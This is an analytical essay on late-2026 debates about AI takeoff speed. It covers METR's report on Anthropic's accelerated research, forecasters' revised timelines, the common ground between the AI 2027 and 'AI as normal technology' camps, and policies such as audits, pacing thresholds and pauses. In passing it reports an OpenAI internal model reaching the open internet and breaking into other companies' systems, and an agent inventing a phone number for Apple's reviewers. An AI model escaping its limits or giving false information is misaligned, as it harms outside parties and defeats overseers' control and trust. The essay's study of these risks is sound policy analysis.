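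People who trust only what they can test themselves have less evidence of the acceleration, because it is clear only when the unreleased models are included, as Mowshowitz noted. A sceptic could object that the best evidence comes from a company that is selling shares, and from models that nobody outside it can use.

METR studied only one company. OpenAI reports that its agents increasingly finish research tasks without help, which is evidence of automation at OpenAI but doesn't show whether its models are improving faster than they used to.

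Naam disputes what the acceleration means. He had calculated that the feedback from better AI to faster research was five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. METR's finding doesn't refute him, because research can double in speed once without continuing to accelerate, but it does cast doubt on his numbers. In METR's earlier survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If AI multiplied Anthropic's pace of progress by about 1.67, and progress increases at most in proportion to research effort, then AI must have multiplied research effort there by at least about 1.67. The lower end of the survey's range therefore looks too small for Anthropic.

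All of these estimates depend on tasks with clear answers. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that the acceleration might be limited to work that a computer can grade and not extend to "messy" tasks. The estimates could also understate the acceleration, because an index can miss the most important improvements. METR noticed that AI's scores in mathematics had not risen much faster than before, even as AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

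### Who changed their forecast

Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the risks of advanced AI, had expected AI to make research only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. He later said he had been seriously wrong, and that the report made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely to him. Shlegeris came to think there was about a one-in-three chance that AI companies would build superintelligence within a year. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected to find much acceleration either.

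| Person or group | Earlier view | View in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Research 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026 | Superintelligence within one to two years much more likely than he had thought |
| Three *AI 2027* authors, then the AI Futures Project | Median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI (2025) | 35 to 65 per cent chance of a similar target before 2028 |
| Christiano | 25 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2040 (2022) | One chance in three of superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows down |
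| Mowshowitz | Already expected rapid acceleration | Slightly faster progress and fewer bottlenecks |

METR's report does not explain all of these changes. It strongly influenced the AI Futures Project's November forecast, but by then the group had also seen a year and a half of other news. Christiano's two forecasts are more than four years apart and concern different events, though a superintelligence able to overthrow the government would certainly be transformative. Patel already expected superintelligence by 2030, and METR's finding is consistent with that date, so he did not have to change it.

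Davidson explained his change of mind in the most detail. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) distinguishes two conclusions that readers tended to conflate: that AI will soon fully automate AI research, and that progress will then keep accelerating until AI reaches superintelligence. Davidson became much more confident in the first, because AI was already better at research, and improving faster, than he had realised. He became only moderately more confident in the second.

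For the second conclusion, he broke the feedback loop into three links and asked what METR's report implied about each.

- **From better models to more research labour.** A moderate rise in the index had brought a large rise in useful labour, so this link is much stronger than he had believed.
- **From more labour to more total research effort.** This link could fail if researchers run short of chips for experiments. A doubling of the pace had not run into that limit, which in his view rules out the strictest bottleneck theories that he has seen economists endorse. But the shortage could still begin to bite a little later, and he always found that version more plausible.
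- **From more effort to better models.** Some of the recent progress came because AI research had become easier, for example in reinforcement learning, where models learn by trial and error. That makes this link somewhat stronger too.

Davidson argues that a sceptic who accepts that progress is faster but denies that AI labour caused it has to believe that ordinary research effort produces more progress than expected, which strengthens the third link. This argument holds only if the acceleration is real and lasting. Ord can accept every score in METR's data but attribute much of the rise to one large training run, which leaves all three links about as strong as before.

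Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised. Employees of the AI companies had said for months that what they saw internally made them expect rapid progress, and he thought others should have assumed they had private evidence like this. In his view, anyone who now had to change their expectations substantially had made a mistake earlier. He has a point, but company employees also have reasons to exaggerate, so an outside evaluator's confirmation should count for more than their word.

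The sceptics had less reason to change their views, and none of their responses required a new forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that they expect rapid progress on research tasks that a computer can check, which is the kind of task METR measured. They also think the important bottlenecks are outside the AI companies, where METR did not look. But they conceded in 2025 that recursive self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong, so if they think the report makes self-improvement more likely, they should be somewhat less confident in their thesis. Hanson offered alternative explanations for the findings, and Ball saw weak recursion in them but almost no strong recursion.

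The gap therefore seems to have closed among people who were already worried about AI but disagreed about how soon to expect trouble. Greenblatt now sounds much more like Mowshowitz. Their disagreement with supporters of the normal-technology view has probably grown, because one side changed its views and the other had little reason to. Bayes' rule implies this result when only one side thinks the evidence favours its own theory.

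But people who change their minds are more likely to say so publicly than people who don't, so a list of public statements is a poor sample. It would be better to ask the same people before and after the report. Comparing the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecasts from October and December 2026 would show whether the report changed the views of anyone who had not already been following the argument closely.

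### What a sceptic would need to see

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In return, METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. METR admitted that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Researchers at both organisations were also very unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

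Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he explained that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster. The safety argument is serious, though a sceptic might suspect the commercial motive. If METR is right, publishing the details that would persuade doubters would also help rivals accelerate.

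Keeping the evidence secret makes METR's report less persuasive to sceptics, and Bayes' rule can illustrate by how much. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace. She thinks METR would be 80 per cent likely to report a doubling if the pace has doubled, and 20 per cent likely if it hasn't. The report should then raise her estimate to 31 per cent. But if she can't inspect the evidence and suspects that worried evaluators would report a doubling half the time even if it hadn't happened, her estimate should rise only to 15 per cent. METR's team had expected little acceleration, which is a reason to trust them more than this.

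Some remedies would not reveal any methods. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts of how a future model would perform. Evaluators with such access could seal their own predictions and publish them once the model is released. If the hidden evidence is as informative as METR says, these predictions should be clearly more accurate than those of outsiders who extend the public trend. Anthropic could also agree to release the redacted passages after a year or two, when rivals would learn less from them.

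Another possibility is to let the sceptics choose an evaluator. Someone whom Narayanan, Kapoor or Naam trusts could read the full report under the same rules as METR and say publicly whether it changed their mind. Readers would still not see the evidence, but they would know whether it had persuaded someone who had expected the opposite.

AI companies could also regularly publish how their research budgets divide between salaries, experiments and AI agents, how their researchers spend their working week, and how fast their training compute is growing. These figures would be especially useful if several companies reported them in the same way. If AI is replacing research labour, spending on agents should rise relative to salaries, and researchers should spend less time on experiments and more on deciding what to try. A sceptic could follow these changes for years without trusting anyone's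 guess about the causes.

Finding out whether AI causes faster progress would require an experiment. Anthropic could randomly assign teams to use either its newest internal model or the previous one for two months, then compare their progress. METR's trials with programmers suggest that people would resent working without AI altogether, but an older model is easier to accept. This experiment would provide much better evidence than a poll on Slack, but it would show only what one generation of models adds, and teams that share their discoveries would make the comparison less reliable.

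All of this now depends on the company's consent. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena what Anthropic knows, including the full report, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A more routine model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the management of American public companies to assess their own financial controls, and requires many of them to have an independent auditor verify the result. An article in the Korea Times proposes extending this to critical AI safety controls. Anthropic has given six outside researchers the same access to its internal systems as its employees have. An auditor with that access could confirm that a company had reported its scores and spending correctly, but the company would still have to run the experiment to show how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

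## Agreeing on near-term predictions and policy while disagreeing about the long run

People who disagree about where AI will end up may still agree about the next few years, or about what governments should do now. The best-known attempt to write down such an agreement is Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which came out in November 2025.

It grew out of the July 2025 workshop, where participants searched for strong near-term disagreements without success. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, took part in that search with Kapoor and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini. Carlini then wrote a first draft from his conversations with both sides. Kapoor, Narayanan, Larsen, Kokotajlo and Lifland revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

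### Eleven points and the disagreements inside them

Two of the essay's 11 points are conditional claims about what the world would be like with and without strong AGI. Three are forecasts, and six concern safety and policy.

| Kind | What both sides accept | What still divides them |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology | The *AI 2027* authors think it might stop being normal somewhat earlier |
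| Conditional | Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal | Whether it is likely; the *AI 2027* authors think so |
| Forecast | AI will soon saturate most existing benchmarks | How much this reveals about real work |
| Forecast | In 2029 AI may still fail at everyday tasks, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived before then | Whether the failures will last five to ten years or much longer |
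| Forecast | AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether a far more important technology will quickly follow |
| Safety | Nobody has solved alignment | Whether other controls would work on superhuman AI |
| Policy | AI should not control critical systems today | The *AI 2027* authors might allow it later, after rigorous proof of safety |
| Policy | Companies should be open about safety, and independent auditors should check them | Nothing stated |
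| Policy | Governments need their own AI expertise | Nothing stated |
| Policy | The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Nothing stated |
| Policy | A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Whether self-improvement would cause an explosion or hit a bottleneck |

The conditional points are partly true by definition. Strong AGI can learn any new task as well as a top human can, so people could no longer move to other work when AI takes over their old tasks. But the authors also made some claims about AI before strong AGI that could turn out false. They expected this earlier AI to speed up research, but not dramatically, and to be mostly a tool that can't work alone for long.

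The agreement on alignment may not last. Both sides want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never to give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They therefore agree about how to handle today's systems, but they still disagree about whether these precautions would work on superhuman AI, which is *AI 2027*'s main concern.

### How the forecasts have held up

The forecast that even ARC-AGI-3 might be saturated by 2027 or 2028 seems to be holding. GPT-6 Astra has scored 99.9 per cent on the benchmark, although only with the more generous harness. Narayanan and Kapoor still hold the same view of what benchmarks mean. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one from June 2026 called "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't".

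Nobody can yet judge the forecast about everyday tasks, which runs to the end of 2029. So far AI remains uneven. The agent that published an iPhone app also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. In *AI #197*, from December 2026, Mowshowitz found that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more intelligent but worse in many practical ways. The forecast's wording also makes it hard to prove wrong. The authors wrote that none of them would be "that surprised" if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight, which is compatible with either outcome. If each had given a probability, others could later score the predictions.

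Some of the people who forecast that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 seem to have stopped believing it, so the two sides no longer share the forecast, though it may still come true. The *AI 2027* team accepted it "only barely" at the time, and their expectations have since moved in both directions. When they published the scenario in April 2025, the medians of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November they were 2030, 2035 and 2033. *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (HotNews.ro, 2026) reported that in January 2026 Kokotajlo's team expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. Ten months later, after METR's study of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Narayanan has not moved in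 the same way, and in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, he still expected AI's effects to take decades.

The authors also expected that in early 2029 AI would not be able to "independently discover new science". This looks doubtful after the year's results in mathematics. The first version of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. According to *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines. But Claude had worked with a mathematician, Levent Alpoge, on a problem that people had posed long before. The forecast has probably failed already if science includes mathematics and an AI counts as independent when people give it the problem. It still holds if the AI must also choose the question and investigate the physical world. The authors could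 have avoided this ambiguity by giving an example of what would count.

AI's effect on the economy has been normal so far. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) cites the journalist Derek Thompson's observations that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. The claims about research look weaker. Anthropic's pace doubled, perhaps mostly because of AI, and some people would call that dramatic. The agents in CRUX's study worked largely alone for six days, but wrote poor papers.

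### Why near-term agreement has a cost

A prediction that both sides make can't show which of them is right. The two teams expected similar events until 2029, so what happens before then probably won't settle their dispute.

Suppose a reader in November 2025 thought the two teams equally likely to be right. *AI 2027* only barely expected the world to reach 2029 without strong AGI, so say it gave this 55 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor published no number, but 99 per cent seems a fair guess. If 2029 begins without strong AGI, the reader's confidence in *AI 2027* should fall from 50 to 36 per cent, a modest change after more than three years. If strong AGI arrives before then, that confidence should rise to 98 per cent, but it would then be too late to prepare.

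The AI Futures Project's newer forecast makes the events of 2027 better evidence about which team is right. The middle of its range is a 50 per cent chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028, and this example assumes that Narayanan and Kapoor would say 1 per cent. If no such AI exists at the end of 2027, a reader who started out 50 per cent confident in the AI Futures Project's view should drop to 34 per cent. Because the teams now disagree more about the near term, the reader can learn as much from about one year as they would have from three under the earlier forecast.

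But this works only if AI companies keep going at full speed, as the AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts. If governments or companies slow AI down in 2027 and nothing dramatic happens, the group can fairly say that its forecast wasn't tested. Slowing down might be wise, but it would make it harder to find out who was right.

The joint essay acknowledged the problem and described ongoing joint work on measurements that could tell the two futures apart early. Narayanan and Kapoor also wanted to turn their own benchmark project into a warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform a field. CSET, the think tank that held the workshop, recommended preparing now even though new data might not settle the dispute.

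### Policies that suit several forecasts

Governments can prepare without settling the dispute by choosing policies that make sense whoever is right. LawAI, a legal research organisation, calls this "optionality". It argues that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, and that what such AI could do and how society should respond are deeply uncertain. It concludes that governments should build abilities useful in many different futures.

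Several of the joint essay's proposals fit this description. Public reports on safety and capabilities give people some warning if AI is about to accelerate. If it isn't, they provide evidence of that and expose ordinary safety failures. Auditors can check the companies' claims in either case, and protected whistleblowers can reveal what the auditors missed. The essay also proposes safe harbours, which protect independent researchers from legal threats when they test AI systems. A government with its own experts will be better at judging this information.

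The next table compares the benefit of two policies with that of doing nothing. The numbers are invented, but they show why such policies attract wide support.

| Policy | If a fast takeoff is coming | If change is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Require audits and public reports | +20 | +1 |
| Pause the training of more capable AI | +60 | −10 |

Someone who gives fast takeoff a 60 per cent chance expects a benefit of 12.4 from audits and 32 from a pause. Someone who gives it 5 per cent expects about 2 from audits and a loss of 6.5 from a pause. Both therefore want audits, but only the first wants a pause.

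Anyone who puts the chance of a fast takeoff above about 14 per cent would prefer a pause to doing nothing. People at 20 and 90 per cent would therefore both support a pause, while people at 10 and 20 per cent would disagree. All of them would support audits, which do some good in both futures. If audits did slightly more harm than good under slow change (−1 instead of +1), the person at 5 per cent would only just support them.

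People who disagree about a pause can both support a commitment to begin one only if tests show that AI has crossed an agreed threshold. Because this pause begins later, it might bring a benefit of 50 under a fast takeoff. If the tests give a false alarm one time in ten under slow change, the expected loss in that case is 1. The person who gives a fast takeoff a 5 per cent chance now expects a small net gain of about 1.6, and the person who gives it 60 per cent still expects almost 30. If false alarms happened half the time, the first person would expect a net loss and withdraw support. The compromise therefore depends on good measurement and on both sides agreeing in advance who decides whether AI has crossed the threshold. The argument over whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold shows how easily such a commitment can go wrong.

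### The 23 recommendations of August 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to help build the tools to "pace" automated AI research. The letter didn't say what pacing would involve. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) tried to specify this in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They found some evidence that companies are getting close to fully automating AI research, but thought that the case for this being dangerous and for pacing as the answer rested more on qualitative arguments.

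In the version proposed by Fist and colleagues, experts would first identify which kinds of automated research could be severely dangerous and set thresholds for them. If AI crossed a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move chips and staff to safety research, defences, or spreading existing AI. Progress might still be much faster than it is today. Fist and colleagues think specific thresholds could help opposing camps compromise, because the camps disagree partly about what level of automation is possible. A sceptic who doubts that AI will ever reach a threshold would give up little by agreeing to it.

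They also made 23 recommendations that they consider worthwhile now, and chose them by five criteria. A policy should:

- target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely;
- not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
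- not create a regulator that others could easily misuse.

The recommendations include incident reports, whistleblower protection, and at least $84 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Others concern cybersecurity, early detection of new diseases, research into verifying international agreements, tighter controls on chip exports to China, and more electricity and data centres for American AI companies.

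The first few of these would suit Narayanan and Kapoor as well as Kokotajlo, but the whole list would not suit everyone. Fist and colleagues want data centres partly because a larger American lead would leave more time for caution, but someone who expects superintelligence next year may not want to give AI companies more computing power. Their third criterion is whether a policy would be a mistake if the danger is small, but none of the five covers whether it would come too late if the danger is near. New transmission lines in the United States, for example, take about ten years on average to plan, permit and build. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz proposes that a good plan can't assume there will be time after 2027, but also can't fail if the crucial events take longer.

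Fist and colleagues would like companies to publish how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI, how often people review AI's work, and how much better their internal models are than their public ones. But they want this disclosure to be voluntary, and would legally require only information about managing risks. Companies could therefore keep secret the figures that would most help to settle the takeoff dispute.

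The report suggested, only as an illustration, that a threshold for cyber risk might be an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used encryption method such as RSA. This example became relevant in early December, when Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* that American security agencies had made a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography, and that leading technology companies and the government were urging a rapid move to new kinds of encryption. He thought the situation was still unclear. If AI had made such a discovery, a threshold would have been useful only if people had already agreed on how to respond.

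### Whether there is a middle ground

Narayanan and Kapoor support agreement on policy but are doubtful about compromise between the underlying beliefs. In their 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that their view and *AI 2027* each form a coherent whole, with its own account of how technology changes society, so someone who takes pieces from both may end up with contradictory beliefs. For the same reason, they expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong "wholesale." They also reject requests to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, because they think detailed scenarios that far ahead make sense only within the other side's worldview.

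This is a good argument against averaging the two stories into one with a medium-sized explosion. But a policymaker can still give one story a 30 per cent chance of being true and the other 70, and check how a policy would work in each. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that a person can coherently accept their argument about the economy without their argument about safety, or the reverse. Thompson's position is close to the first of these. He accepts their account of jobs, but thinks the risks of AI justify "extraordinary" action by the government.

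Agreement on policies has not been enough to get them enacted. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in May 2026 that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, audits and safe harbours, which both camps support. They blame the fact that too many people in the federal government can block a decision. They had warned in 2025 that if governments can't manage the easy policies, there is little hope for the radical ones. According to Fist and colleagues, members of Congress had introduced bills on incident reporting and whistleblowers by August, and California and New York had passed laws on safety frameworks. Neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose that one of its internal models had reached the open internet and broken into other companies' systems.

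### Restricting AI or spreading it

The joint essay supports spreading AI through the economy, partly because defenders can use it against new threats. Its coauthors disagree more when spreading AI also helps attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm. They argue that restrictions depend on a single barrier, which is weak because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. Keeping dangerous abilities out of circulation would require ever stronger controls on what companies and researchers may publish.

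Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is software that searches automatically for security flaws. For years, anyone could download such tools, which search on a scale no person could match. Defenders gained more than attackers because they had better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now.

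Fist and colleagues agree about resilience but see biology as a harder case. Attackers mostly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can supply more quickly than the factories, equipment and stockpiles that defenders need. If they are right, wider access to AI could help attackers more than defenders in biology, even if it does the opposite in cybersecurity. Both teams favour screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not a threat comes from AI. So they could agree on the defences and still disagree about whether a company should release a particular model.

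Resilience is also a less complete answer for people who fear AI itself. If the main danger is a misaligned superintelligence, giving AI more work in companies and governments could make people more dependent on a system they can't control. The essay's solution is to spread AI while keeping it away from critical systems, but that gets harder as businesses give AI more responsibility.

### Whether to slow AI development

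By the end of 2026, the policy people disagreed about most was slowing AI down. Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Amodei published a second essay on pacing, with a five-part plan for legislation. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can worry less about the speed of development, and would focus on deployment instead, because AI does good or harm only once someone deploys it. Kokotajlo's side can reply that AI companies deploy their newest models internally first, perhaps before anyone outside knows the models exist.

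People who want to slow AI development also need a way to measure its speed. OpenAI has suggested using a model's perplexity after its initial training, which measures how badly it predicts text. Companies could compare this number over the years, but it doesn't capture the effects of later training, so a company could stay within a limit on perplexity and still make its models much more capable.

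A slowdown among rivals would also require them to check on each other. Fist and colleagues describe electricity meters that could help show whether a data centre is training a model or only running one, and spot checks that repeat a small sample of the centre's calculations. Neither method is ready, and by one optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on verifying how others use AI chips. Fist and colleagues warn that without such tools, "pacing" could come to mean a complete pause enforced by inspections or by shutting down data centres.

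Noah Smith doubts that slowing AI development would help much. He argues on his blog, Noahpinion, that if AI can cause an intelligence explosion once it reaches some level of capability, halving the pace of development would only delay the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He thinks only a complete halt would prevent it, and that competition between companies and countries makes a halt impossible. He also expects alignment research to fall behind as soon as an explosion begins.

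If Smith is right, a pause under fast takeoff is worth less than the table above assumes. If it were worth 10 instead of 60, someone who gives fast takeoff a 60 per cent chance would expect a benefit of only 2 from a pause, compared with 12.4 from audits, and would rank the two policies in the same order as the sceptic who gives it 5 per cent. But two extra years may be worth more than Smith allows, since people could use them to secure computer systems and develop verification. Christiano's proposed pause would also last until safety had improved, not for a fixed time, so its value depends on whether countries could sustain it.

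Smith's second argument is that even without an explosion, AI will surpass people in most fields within fairly few years if it keeps improving at its present rate. In three years it went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that had defeated mathematicians. He therefore sees no obvious reason why an explosion would be more dangerous than current progress. Speed does matter, though, because faster progress leaves people less time to notice and correct mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor would also dispute his premise, since they expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for decades. But anyone who accepts the premise has good reason to start preparing before the argument about takeoff is settled.
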